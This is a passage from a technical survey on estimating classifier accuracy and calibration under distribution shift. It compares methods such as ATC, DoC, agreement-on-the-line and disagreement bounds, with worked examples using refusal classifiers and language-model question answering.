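On new kinds of corruption, the regression form had an error of 3.9 points, against 7.6 for AC. The Fréchet distance, which measures how far the network's internal features have moved between two datasets, did as well as the regression form on these corruptions, but it did worse than AC on the natural shifts, even though AC uses no labelled shifted data. Success on artificial corruptions is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on data that change for other reasons.

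All the methods did badly on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that its makers selected to defeat ImageNet classifiers. Accuracy fell by an average of 87 points on it. AC's error was 47.6 points, and DoC's was 38.9 when its regression was fitted on corruptions and 29.3 when it was fitted on natural shifts. Jailbreaks resemble ImageNet-A more than they resemble blurred photographs, since people keep and share the prompts that work.

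### Agreement between many models

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses the predictions of a collection of networks. Earlier research had found that, for many shifts, the accuracies of different models on source and target data lie close to a straight line. A developer could use that line to estimate a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy, but fitting it requires target labels. Baek and colleagues found that the agreement between pairs of networks, the share of items on which both predict the same label, often follows almost the same line. Agreement can be measured without labels, so a developer can use it to estimate the line.

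To use this, a developer computes the agreement of every pair of networks on source and on target data and fits a line to the results. The slope $a$ and intercept $b$ then convert source accuracy into an estimate of target accuracy:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_T) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_S) + b$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit function, which converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve and makes the points lie closer to a straight line. For a newly collected version of ImageNet, the agreement line had a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. A network with 80% source accuracy would therefore have an estimated accuracy of 70.7%. The line through the true accuracies (slope 0.946, intercept −0.309) gives 68.7%, so the estimate would be two percentage points too high.

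The method can be checked without target labels, because if the agreements do not fall on a line, the accuracies probably don't either. On the six shifts with a strong linear pattern, the line explained at least 97% of the variation in agreement. It explained only 23% on Camelyon17, which contains tissue images from different hospitals, and 42% on photographs from wildlife cameras. The best version of the method had errors of about two points or less on most of the shifts with a strong linear pattern and about five points on these other two, where ATC's errors were about 12 points. Baek and colleagues conclude that their method does better even where the linear pattern does not hold, although AC was slightly closer on the wildlife photographs, with an error of 4.46 points against 4.95.

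The check shows only whether one pattern holds, and researchers have observed that pattern in neural networks without fully explaining it. For other kinds of classifier, such as random forests, the agreement line and the accuracy line had different slopes. The method also uses more information than ATC or DoC, and most of the tests used at least 150 trained networks per shift. A developer with only one network can substitute copies of it saved during training, which gave errors of 2.19 points on a newly collected CIFAR-10 set and 3.61 on the new ImageNet one.

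### Fixing the mix of labels

Under a shift, classifiers commonly predict some labels too often and others too rarely. Lu and colleagues found that the worse this distortion was, the further average confidence strayed from accuracy. Their method, confidence optimal transport (COT), assumes that the true labels occur as often in the target data as in the source data, and constrains the estimate to match those frequencies.

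COT assigns a label to every target item, keeping the labels in the same proportions as in the source data. Among the assignments that do this, it picks the one with the highest average classifier probability for the assigned labels, and its estimated error rate is 1 minus that average. AC does the same calculation without the constraint on proportions, so every item gets its most probable label. COT's error estimate is therefore never lower than AC's.

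The screening classifier from the previous section shows the effect. Suppose that it answered every request in the target data, with the same ten confidences as before. AC would still estimate an accuracy of 80.3%. COT has to label four requests "refuse", because four of the ten source requests deserved a refusal. It picks the four with the lowest confidence (.72, .70, .65 and .55), since relabelling these adds the least to the estimated error. The estimated number of errors rises from 1.97 to 3.21, so the estimated accuracy falls to 67.9%.

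If four of the requests were harmful, COT has detected errors that AC missed. If none was, the classifier has made no mistakes, and COT's estimate is worse than AC's. The share of harmful requests in real traffic can change from week to week, so COT's assumption that it stays fixed is a poor fit for refusals.

Lu and colleagues also built COTT, a version with a threshold. As in ATC, they set the threshold so that the share of source items with a cost above it equals the source error rate. On unseen subgroups, COTT had an error of 5.94 points on Entity-30 and 10.46 on Nonliving-26, compared with 8.57 and 16.56 for ATC. COTT also did best on corrupted ImageNet photographs, where the assumption holds because damaging a photograph does not change its label. On the datasets where label frequencies change, no method was consistently best, and on one of them, a set of toxic comments, COTT did worse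 than plain AC.

### Scores that need a fitted line

Some later methods produce a score that rises and falls with accuracy rather than an estimate of accuracy. Their developers report $R^2$, the share of the variation in true accuracy that a straight-line fit on the scores explains. Even when $R^2$ is 1 and the line fits perfectly, converting a score into a percentage requires labelled target sets to fit the line. A high $R^2$ also does not imply a low estimation error, since a method that overestimated every accuracy by exactly 20 points would have an $R^2$ of 1.

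Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *MANO*, trace part of the trouble to the softmax function. Its exponential magnifies errors in the logits, so small errors can make a classifier very confident. Their method, MaNo, measures how uncertain the classifier looks over the whole target set. If the classifier looks confident, MaNo uses softmax. Otherwise, it replaces the exponential of each logit $z$ with $1 + z + z^2/2$, which grows much more slowly. For logits of 10, 5 and 0, softmax gives a confidence of 0.99, and the replacement gives roughly three quarters. MaNo then combines all the resulting values into one score that gives most weight to the largest.

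MaNo improved on ATC most under natural shifts. On DomainNet, a benchmark of images in several styles, MaNo had an average $R^2$ of 0.899, compared with 0.507 for ATC. On corrupted ImageNet photographs the two were close, at 0.993 for MaNo and 0.976 for ATC.

In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025), Deng, Tu and colleagues compared 12 scores, including ATC, DoC, COT and MaNo. They argue that confidence should be combined with dispersity, which is how evenly the predictions spread over the labels, because a classifier that confidently gives nearly everything the same label is probably failing. Their preferred score, the nuclear norm, is computed from a table of softmax values with one row per target item and one column per label. It is largest when the individual predictions are confident and together cover all the labels evenly. Its average $R^2$ was 0.984, against 0.891 for ATC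 and 0.865 for DoC.

ATC's results depended heavily on the network. On the same corrupted ImageNet photographs, its $R^2$ was 0.977 for a vision transformer and 0.409 for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network.

Deng and colleagues made some labels rarer than others in the target data. When the rarest label had less than 0.4 times as many items as the most common, the nuclear norm, COT and the other scores that combine confidence with dispersity became less reliable, while AC and DoC kept tracking accuracy. This matters for refusals because the imbalance can be far greater. If only 1% of requests are harmful, a good refusal classifier should give nearly every request the same label.

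### Errors on individual labels

Li and colleagues ran the largest tests in this group, covering 6,572 test settings over six tasks. Their method, MOVAL, fits a separate parameter for each predicted label. Three of the tasks were classification (unbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and photographs of skin lesions from several institutions), and three involved outlining lesions or organs in MRI scans. In the two CIFAR sets, the most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest.

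Across the classification tasks, using separate parameters for each class lowered ATC's average error in estimating accuracy from 4.38 to 3.50 points, or from 4.45 to 2.93 with temperature scaling applied first. DoC improved less, from 10.40 to 9.76. The advantage grew when the mix of labels changed. On CIFAR-10 target data that held only the two rarest classes, the class-specific methods had an average error of 21.7 points and the ordinary ones 27.0, both too large to be of much practical use.

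Li and colleagues also estimated sensitivity, the share of items in a class that the classifier labels correctly. For the label "refuse", this is 1 minus the harmful compliance rate. The average error was 20.4 points with the ordinary methods and 15.0 with the class-specific ones, several times the error for accuracy.

### Testing for a drop in accuracy

A developer who only needs to know whether accuracy has fallen too far can use the method in *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, ICML 2025). It uses labelled data to learn how features of the classifier's output, such as its confidence, relate to the chance that a prediction is correct. It then estimates that chance for every item in the test set and in the new data, and compares the two averages with a statistical test. The new data pass only if the test rules out a drop in accuracy larger than a margin the developer chose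 beforehand.

This test suits a release decision better than a single percentage because the developer has to state in advance how large a drop is acceptable. It accounts for chance variation in the samples, but like AC, it still requires the estimated chances of being correct to stay accurate on the new data.

### Which comparisons are fair

Nearly every method did best overall in the paper that introduced it, so the choice of testbed matters as much as the ranking. The safest comparisons are between methods that appear in the same table and use the same information. ATC and the direct form of DoC both need labelled source data and a single network, so their results in Garg and colleagues' testbed are directly comparable. Disagreement needs a second network, the regression form of DoC needs labelled shifted sets, and Baek and colleagues' method needs a collection of networks. COT adds an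 assumption about label frequencies that most of the benchmarks happen to satisfy.

Some comparisons give the older methods an advantage. Baek and colleagues ran ATC, DoC and AC with and without temperature scaling and reported whichever result was better. Nobody could make that choice in practice, since it requires target labels.

Results for the same dataset also differ between papers. In RxRx1, the classifier has to identify which genetic treatment cells received from microscope images of them. The shift comes from differences between batches of experiments. Garg and colleagues report an error of 4.47 points for ATC and 5.98 for DoC. Lu and colleagues found 6.86 for ATC and 8.44 for DoC, with AC lower than both at 5.21. In Baek and colleagues' tests, DoC had an error of 0.75, against 2.97 for ATC. On the toxic comments, ATC had a lower error than DoC in Garg and colleagues' testbed but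 a higher one in Lu and colleagues'.

The choice of networks explains part of this. MaNo's average $R^2$ on corrupted ImageNet photographs was 0.993 when Xie and colleagues tested it on three residual networks, but 0.814 when Deng and colleagues tested it on five other networks. Most of the difference comes from ConvNeXt, where $R^2$ was 0.391. On DenseNet it was 0.981, close to the original result. A developer would have to test a method on their own classifier, with labelled data from several shifts, before relying on its published ranking.

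The effect of unseen subgroups was more stable. Garg and colleagues and Lu and colleagues trained their own networks, and on Entity-13, Entity-30 and Nonliving-26 all but one of the results in both comparisons showed a larger error on unseen subgroups than on familiar ones. The exception was ATC with negative entropy on Entity-30 in Lu and colleagues' tests, with an error of 8.57 points on unseen subgroups and 9.08 on familiar ones. Even for COTT, the most accurate method on these datasets, the error on Nonliving-26 rose from 3.34 points on familiar subgroups to 10.46 on unseen ones.

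## When do the estimates go wrong, and why can no method avoid it?

The bias of an estimator is its estimate minus the true accuracy, so a positive bias makes the classifier look better than it is. Each method's bias has an exact formula containing a quantity that depends on the target labels, so developers can use the formulas to understand the errors but not to correct them.

### The bias of each estimator

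Write $a_T$ for the true accuracy on target data, and $g_S = \bar c_S - a_S$ and $g_T = \bar c_T - a_T$ for the overconfidence gaps on source and target data. AC reports $\bar c_T$, so its bias is the target gap:

$$\bar c_T - a_T = g_T$$

DoC reports $a_S - (\bar c_S - \bar c_T)$, so its bias is the change in the gap:

$$a_S - \bar c_S + \bar c_T - a_T = g_T - g_S$$

If a classifier is overconfident by 7 points on source data and by 20 points on target data, AC overestimates its target accuracy by 20 points and DoC by 13. DoC can also do worse than AC. If the classifier is underconfident by 9 points on source data and its average confidence equals its accuracy on target data, AC is exact and DoC's estimate is 9 points too high.

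For ATC, split the target items by whether their score is above the threshold and whether the classifier was right. The estimate counts every item above the threshold, right or wrong. The true accuracy counts every right item, above or below. The right items above the threshold appear in both counts and cancel, which leaves

$$\text{bias of ATC} = \text{share wrong above the threshold} - \text{share right below it}$$

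On source data the threshold makes these two shares equal. Here is a case with 1,000 items in each dataset:

| | Above, right | Above, wrong | Below, right | Below, wrong | ATC estimate | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 840 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 90% | 90% |
| Target | 810 | 90 | 30 | 70 | 90% | 84% |

On the target data, 90 items are wrong above the threshold and 30 are right below it, so ATC's accuracy estimate is 6 points too high. The same formula applies within a single predicted label. For example, among the requests that a screening classifier answers, ATC undercounts harmful compliances whenever those above the threshold outnumber the correct answers below it.

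In this example, all 1,000 target confidences could be identical to the source confidences. AC and DoC would then give the same estimates as before, even though accuracy fell by 6 points. Accuracy fell because the classifier is right less often at a given confidence. Above the threshold, its accuracy dropped from 93% to 90%, and below it, from 60% to 30%. Fitting a threshold does not protect against this kind of shift.

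### Confidence after a shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured how calibration changes as data move away from the training distribution. They distorted test photographs in 16 ways at five strengths each, and compared several methods for producing confidences. With every method, accuracy and calibration worsened as the distortion grew. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, the median ECE over the 80 distortions was 12.7%, and for a quarter of them it was 28.8% or more. AC's estimation error is at most the ECE, because the ECE is never smaller than the overconfidence gap.

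Good calibration on the original test data did not usually carry over to the distorted data. The most robust method was an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. Its median ECE on the same distortions was 3.7%.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent image classifiers with three older ones. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the recent ones were underconfident. ConvNeXt, for example, was right on 86.2% of images with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4%, while an older vision transformer was right on 81.8% with an ECE of 3.8%. Distribution shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in both groups, which made the older networks more overconfident but moved the recent ones closer to calibration. On the newly collected ImageNet set, ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the recent networks and rose by 1.6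 to 5.1 points for the older ones.

When an underconfident classifier becomes better calibrated under shift, AC becomes more accurate but DoC becomes less accurate, because DoC's bias includes the gap between confidence and accuracy on the source data. A developer who learned from older networks that DoC is safer could therefore pick the wrong method for a newer one.

The improvement disappeared when Hekler and colleagues retrained the networks on photographs of skin lesions and then distorted the images. Calibration error rose with classification error for every architecture, including the recent ones. They attribute the good results on ImageNet to pretraining on very large amounts of similar data.

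The worst recent results come from satellite images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 pretrained networks on four classification tasks, adding simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. Mean accuracy was 84% on clear images, 34% under moderate cloud and 15% under the heaviest cloud. Nearly every network was overconfident, and became more so as the cloud thickened. ECE was below 4% on average for clear images and between 32% and 82% under the heaviest cloud, where AC would be of no use.

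Lehmann and colleagues suggest why confidence fails to fall. The internal features of networks pretrained on satellite images changed little when cloud covered the scene, although they lost as much useful information as those of other networks. Confidence depends on those features, so it hardly changed either. On images whose features had changed more than usual, about 14% of these networks' predictions were both wrong and highly confident, compared with 6% for networks pretrained on ordinary photographs. The evidence is correlational, and they present the explanation as a hypothesis.

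*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) reports that classifiers adapted from foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data, were substantially better calibrated under shift than classifiers trained from scratch. An additional test indicated that this was due to the pretraining and not to the models' size. So pretraining can help, but the satellite and skin-lesion results show that a developer can't count on it for a particular task.

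Testing calibration on source data does not establish how well calibrated a network will be on shifted data. Lehmann and colleagues ranked their 16 networks by calibration on clear images and again under moderate cloud. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Choosing the network that was best calibrated on clear images would therefore have been little better than choosing at random for calibration under cloud.

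### Why temperature scaling on source data does not cure this

Temperature scaling applies one fixed formula to the logits, so two requests with the same logits always get the same confidence. It can't correct for a change in how often the classifier is right at those logits.

Suppose a classifier with two labels is 0.9 confident on a group of source requests and right on 80% of them. Scaling with a temperature of about 1.6 lowers the confidence to 0.8, which matches the accuracy. After a shift, the classifier is still 0.9 confident on the same kind of request but is right on only 60%. The scaled confidence is still 0.8, now 20 points too high. The right temperature would be about 5.4, but the developer would need target labels to find it. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) makes the same point about choosing a temperature and proposes a replacement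 that needs no labels. It adjusts a foundation model's confidences to match those of a second model on the target data. The estimate then depends on how well calibrated the second model is on that data, and according to the paper, that model is likely to be somewhat overconfident under shift.

Temperature scaling often reduces the error without removing it. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Ovadia and colleagues, it cut the median ECE from 12.7% to 4.9%, but a quarter of the distortions still had an ECE of 18% or more. On a dataset of advertising clicks, where they simulated shift by randomly replacing some input values, temperature scaling instead raised the median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3%.

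Temperature scaling on source data raises the confidence of the underconfident networks to the right level, and the shift then pushes it too high. Without scaling, the two errors would have partly cancelled. Hekler and colleagues found that scaling increased the ECE of EVA, one of the recent networks, by 1.8 points at the second-highest distortion strength and by 3.4 points at the highest.

More elaborate methods than temperature scaling have not solved the problem. Lehmann and colleagues fitted the temperature on 400 clear images per task, but neither that nor an ensemble of five classifiers on the same features offset the effect of the cloud. A Gaussian process, which treats the classifier itself as uncertain, roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

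### The impossibility result

Garg and colleagues proved that the problem goes beyond confidence scores. Their Proposition 1 assumes that a developer knows the exact distribution of source inputs and labels and the exact distribution of target inputs, which is more than any real developer knows. Without further assumptions, this knowledge determines the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if it determines $p_T(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input on target data.

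If the developer knows how likely each label is for every input, they can compute how often any classifier is right. If they don't, at least two different labellings, A and B, fit everything they know. Suppose a classifier picks a label that is less likely under A than under B wherever the two differ. It makes more mistakes if A is true than if B is true. The developer's data are the same in both cases, so any calculation from those data gives the same answer, which must be wrong in at least one case.

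Knowing $p_T(y \mid x)$ is also enough to build the best possible classifier for the target data. So estimating the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is as hard as finding the best one. Two labellings may give a particular classifier the same accuracy, but a developer who doesn't know the labellings can't tell when they do. It follows that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift (Corollary 1).

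Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two normal distributions. With numbers filled in and refusals as the subject, the example runs as follows. Each request has one feature $x$, a measure of how dangerous it looks. Among source requests, $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 for benign requests and mean 2 for harmful ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. Nine in ten source requests are benign. In the target data, $x$ follows a mixture of the same two curves, but in proportions of 60 to 40. Two explanations fit equally well:

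- **Label shift.** Harmful requests have become more common, from 10% to 40% of the total, and requests of each kind look the same as before.
- **Covariate shift.** Users send more requests with a high $x$, but a request with a given $x$ is exactly as likely to be harmful as before. In this case about 22% of target requests are harmful.

A classifier that refuses every request with $x$ above 1 has an error rate of 15.9% on source data. The rate stays at 15.9% under label shift but rises to 23.5% under covariate shift, because the classifier then receives many more requests with $x$ between 1 and 2.1. It refuses all of these, although at the source odds most are benign. A method that gives the right error rate in one case is 7.6 points off in the other.

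Garg and colleagues state that the two error rates differ for every classifier, but the rates are equal for a classifier that refuses above about 1.46. The mistake comes from a sign error in their derivation. The corollary still holds, because proving it requires only one classifier with two different error rates.

Collecting more unlabelled traffic does not help, because it describes the input distribution more exactly but can't reveal which of the compatible labellings produced the data. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a related result for methods that output a set of labels meant to contain the true one.

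### What an assumption about the shift buys

Each explanation in the example gives the developer a working method if they assume it is true. Under label shift, the developer reweights the labelled source items to match the target label frequencies. In the example, each benign source request would get a weight of 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds, and each harmful one a weight of 0.4/0.1, or four. The developer can estimate the target frequencies from unlabelled data, provided the inputs for different labels have sufficiently different distributions. Under covariate shift, the developer weights each source item by $p_T(x)/p_S(x)$, which is how common the input is in the target data relative to the source data.

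The second method requires that each input have the same label probabilities in the source and target data, and that the source data cover every kind of input in the target data. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) sets out these conditions for language models that act as judges. A new style of jailbreak violates the second condition because the source data contains no requests of that style to reweight. The paper also warns that bad results from one reweighting procedure do not show that the label probabilities have changed, since the procedure itself may be at fault.

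ATC also rests on an assumption, though a less explicit one. Garg and colleagues built a small model in which it holds exactly. Adapted to refusals, the model gives each request two features. $x_1$ describes the request's real content and is spread evenly between 1 and 5 for harmful requests and between −5 and −1 for benign ones, so its sign always matches the kind of request. $x_2$ describes the wording and is +1 if the wording is alarming and −1 if it is plain. Wording usually matches content, but the question about how to kill a Python process is an exception.

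Suppose the classifier computes $z = 3x_1 + 6x_2$ and refuses if $z$ is positive. Its confidence is $1/(1+e^{-|z|})$. When wording and content match, it is always right and very confident. When they conflict because a harmful request is in plain words, $z$ is $3x_1 - 6$, so the classifier wrongly answers whenever $x_1$ is below 2. This happens for a quarter of such requests, and by symmetry the classifier wrongly refuses a quarter of benign requests in alarming words.

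If 10% of source requests are conflicting, the source error is 2.5%. ATC therefore sets its threshold at a confidence of 0.82, so that 2.5% of source requests fall below it. Among harmful requests in plain words, those below the threshold have $x_1$ between 1.5 and 2.5. The classifier is wrong on those with $x_1$ below 2 and right on the rest. It is also wrong on the requests with $x_1$ between 1 and 1.5, but its confidence on them is above the threshold. There are as many of these as there are requests below the threshold that it classifies correctly.

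If conflicting requests rise from 10% to 50% of the traffic, accuracy falls to 87.5%, and ATC estimates exactly that. The shift multiplies the wrong requests above the threshold and the right ones below it by the same factor, so the two groups are still equal in size. AC estimates 94.4% and DoC 93.0%.

ATC can stop being exact when the requests change within the conflicting group, as in Garg and colleagues' case where the range of the first feature shrinks. Suppose $x_1$ for harmful requests now runs only from 1 to 2.25, as it might if users stopped making blatantly harmful requests, and the benign range shrinks in the same way. The classifier is now wrong on 80% of conflicting requests, but only 60% of them fall below the threshold. If half the traffic is conflicting, accuracy is 60% but ATC estimates 70%. The estimate is too high because the shift removed some correctly classified requests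 below the threshold but no misclassified ones above it. In this example, ATC stays exact as long as the range extends to at least 2.5.

Even when the assumption holds, the theorem gives only a loose guarantee. Its margin of error depends on the number of conflicting source requests, because only those contain errors. With 10,000 source requests, 1,000 of them conflicting, the theorem guarantees with 95% probability that ATC's estimate is within about 7 percentage points of the true accuracy.

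### A bound in place of an estimate

The methods so far give a best guess of the error rate. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, instead look for an upper limit. Their method trains a second classifier, the critic, to disagree with the first as much as possible on target data while still agreeing with it on source data. If even the critic rarely disagrees with the first classifier on target data, the first classifier's predictions probably don't differ much from the true labels either.

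Write $\epsilon_S(h, h')$ and $\epsilon_T(h, h')$ for the share of source and target items on which classifiers $h$ and $h'$ give different labels. The disagreement discrepancy is

$$\Delta(h, h') = \epsilon_T(h, h') - \epsilon_S(h, h')$$

If $h'$ is replaced by the true labelling $y^*$, disagreement with it is just the error rate, so the target error of $h$ is exactly its source error plus $\Delta(h, y^*)$. The developer doesn't know $y^*$ on target data. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labelling, $\Delta(h, y^*) \le \Delta(h, h')$. Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

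$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \hat\epsilon_S(h) + \hat\Delta(h, h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4n_T)\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S n_T}}$$

where hats mark values measured on samples, and $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the sample sizes. Suppose a classifier has a source error of 5%, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of source items and 20% of target items. The first two terms give 5 + 18 = 23%. With 5,000 items in each sample and $\delta = 0.01$, the last term adds 4.8 points, so the error is at most 27.8%.

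The critic must be simple, or it could contradict the classifier everywhere on the target data and the bound would be useless. Rosenfeld and Garg use linear functions of the classifier's internal features or of its logits. They justify this by earlier evidence that simple functions of a network's features can remain accurate under shift. They compared the bound with the other estimators on 11 image datasets, with these results for classifiers trained in the ordinary way or with two of the four methods they tested for adapting to target data:

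| Method | Average estimation error (points) | Shifts where it did not overestimate accuracy | Average overestimate on the others (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 10.6 | 12% | 11.8 |
| DoC | 10.5 | 17% | 12.2 |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30% | 8.4 |
| COT | 6.9 | 26% | 8.5 |
| Bound, logits | 15.0 | 99% | 0.1 |
| Bound, logits, without the last term | 8.3 | 76% | 7.2 |

ATC had the lowest average error but overestimated accuracy on 70% of the shifts. The bound almost never did, but its average error was more than twice as large. Rosenfeld and Garg also tried adding a safety margin to the older methods, choosing margins on all but one dataset and testing them on the remaining one. The adjusted estimates fell somewhat short of the intended reliability and had larger average errors than the bound.

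The assumption is easier to reason about than ATC's, and Rosenfeld and Garg could predict one way it would fail. Some training methods penalise a network for having features that distinguish source from target data. A critic can only agree with the network on source data and disagree on target data by using such features, so training it produces too little disagreement. For networks trained this way, the version based on logits held on only 75% of shifts.

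A second reason for doubt with refusals is that jailbreak users choose their prompts to defeat the classifier. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that a bound need not cover the worst possible labelling because nobody chose the target data in this way. Apart from sampling error, the bound holds exactly when its assumption does, so its success on 11 image datasets is evidence that the assumption held there, but does not prove that it holds for a stream of adversarial requests.

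### When the policy changes and the traffic does not

A new usage policy is the clearest case of the impossibility result. Users send the same requests as before, but some that deserved an answer now deserve a refusal. The distribution of inputs and the model's confidences do not change. Most research on calibration under shift does not cover this case because it studies changes in the inputs. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) points out this gap in earlier work, including work by Ovadia et al. and Guillory et al. It studies a different kind of label change, from a single label per item to the full distribution of annotators' answers.

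Suppose a screening classifier handles 1,000 requests, of which 20 deserve a refusal under the old policy. It refuses 18 of these and also refuses 8 benign requests, so its accuracy is 99%. The new policy forbids another 30 requests, all of which the classifier answers:

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that deserve a refusal | 20 | 50 |
| Harmful compliances | 2 | 32 |
| Harmful compliance rate | 10% | 64% |
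| Accuracy | 99% | 96% |
| DoC and ATC estimate of accuracy | 99% | 99% |

DoC and ATC return the source accuracy because the confidence scores they use have not changed. Fitting separate thresholds or offsets for each label makes no difference, since the scores within each label have not changed either. AC returns the same mean confidence as before.

The disagreement bound fails as well. When source and target requests come from the same distribution, any critic disagrees with the classifier equally often on both, so the discrepancy is zero apart from sampling error. With large samples the bound approaches the old error rate of 1%, while the true rate is 4%. Its derivation assumes that both datasets share the same true labelling, but the new policy changed which labels are correct.

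Sometimes a developer can treat a policy change as a shift in the inputs. For example, OpenAI applies stricter rules to users it believes are under 18. If the recorded input includes the estimated age, the rule stays fixed and only the mix of ages varies. The developer can then reweight the source data, provided they include enough labelled requests from users in each age group.

Otherwise, the remedy is for reviewers to relabel the source set under the new policy. The developer then compares the new labels with the classifier's decisions, which measures accuracy directly if the traffic has not changed. If it has, the relabelled set becomes the new source data, and the estimators can account for the change in traffic under their usual assumptions.

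Relabelling everything may cost too much, but a small labelled sample can help a lot when there are several classifiers to compare. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 to 100 labelled items with 1,000 unlabelled ones on tasks that included content moderation. The method models how the scores of all the classifiers are distributed for each true label, then uses this to infer the missing labels. Its estimation error was about a fifth of the error from using the labelled items alone. The method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled items come from the same distribution, so reviewers have to draw the sample from current traffic and label it under the current policy.

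## Do the estimates carry over to language models that answer questions?

Questions with a known right answer are an easier test of these methods than refusals, because grading the answers doesn't require a policy. On multiple-choice questions, a language model is an ordinary classifier. Its softmax values for the option letters give a confidence, so AC, DoC and ATC apply unchanged. If the model writes its answer freely, the developer first has to turn the text into a single confidence score.

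### Three scores for a written answer

The cheapest score uses the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. For an answer of $J$ tokens with probabilities $p_j$, the average token log-probability is

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \log p_j$$

The exponential of the mean log-probability is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.74 for three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9. Averaging keeps long answers from scoring low just for being long, but it also lets high-probability tokens raise the score when one important token is uncertain. Suppose a model picks option B with probability 0.4 and then copies out the three tokens of that option with near certainty. The geometric mean is about 0.80, although the model was unsure of the only token that mattered. *Ranked from Within* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in models that answer questions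 about images, and also tries a score based on the least likely token alone.

Token probabilities measure confidence in a particular wording, and the same answer can be worded in many ways. A model might write "Canberra" with probability 0.50, "It's Canberra" with 0.30, "The capital is Canberra" with 0.15 and "Sydney" with 0.05. It is 95% sure of Canberra, but its most likely reply has a probability of only 0.50. If it answers a sum with "7" with probability 0.60 and gives other numbers the rest of the time, the sum gets a higher score even though the model is less sure of its answer.

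Measuring agreement among repeated samples avoids this problem. The developer samples several answers to the same question and calculates the share that match the one given, whatever their wording. This requires a rule for deciding when two answers match. For arithmetic, comparing the final numbers is enough, but free text needs another model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. The choice of rule matters. Tu and colleagues found that a common measure of text similarity gave the single letters "A" and "B" a similarity of 0.998. Agreement also takes a lot of compute, since each question needs many answers, and it measures how consistently the model gives an answer rather than whether the answer is right.

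The third score is stated confidence, where the developer asks the model how likely its answer is to be correct. This score no longer depends on how the answer is worded, but the stated number is generated text and may not match the model's actual success rate.

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, compared the scores on nine open models that write out their reasoning before answering. The table shows average ECE in percentage points, on two sets of maths problems and three sets of factual questions:

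| Score | Maths | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, whole response | 10.2 | 29.3 |
| Token probabilities, final answer only | 14.7 | 44.5 |
| Stated confidence | 13.5 | 40.1 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 3.7 | 14.4 |

Agreement was by far the best calibrated. Scoring only the final answer did worse than scoring the whole response, probably because a model usually reaches its answer in the reasoning and then copies it. All four scores were much worse on the factual questions, which the models more often got wrong.

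### ATC on question answering

The setting closest to ordinary classification is a reading test in which the model marks where the answer starts and ends in a given passage, so it chooses from a finite list. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) used language models such as GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, fine-tuned on questions about Wikipedia articles, with similar questions about other texts as the target data. Its main method fits a line to the agreement between pairs of models, as Baek and colleagues did for image classifiers. The errors below are percentages of the true score, so an error of 24% on a true score of 60% would be about 14 points.

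| Target passages | Agreement line | ATC | DoC | AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia articles | 6.3 | 5.2 | 7.5 | 26.0 |
| New York Times | 1.6 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 26.0 |
| Reddit | 3.6 | 19.1 | 9.2 | 30.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 3.6 | 24.4 | 7.3 | 34.9 |

The models did almost as well on the first two sets as on the source data, so there was little drop to detect. On Reddit and Amazon text, where they did worse, ATC's error was two to three times DoC's. Garg and colleagues found the opposite order on images.

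The agreement line was the most accurate method on three of the four sets, but it needs a group of models that make different mistakes. Fine-tuning copies of one model from different random starting values for the final layer produced enough variety. Training the copies on different subsets of the data gave too little variety and raised the error on Amazon text from 6.3% to 16.2%. The method was also unreliable for pre-trained models used without fine-tuning. A developer with a single finished chat model would therefore have to train several variants to use the method.

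Tu and colleagues tested ATC on several dozen models and nine benchmarks of open-ended and multiple-choice questions about images. They measured only how well each method ranks the models by accuracy, not how close its estimates are. Ranking the models by the probability of their least likely token gave an average rank correlation with true accuracy of 0.76. ATC used the same token score with a threshold fitted on a different benchmark, and its correlation averaged 0.63, ranging from 0.95 on questions about charts to 0.28 on one set of questions about text in images. The threshold made the ranking worse on average because the scale of the scores differs between benchmarks.

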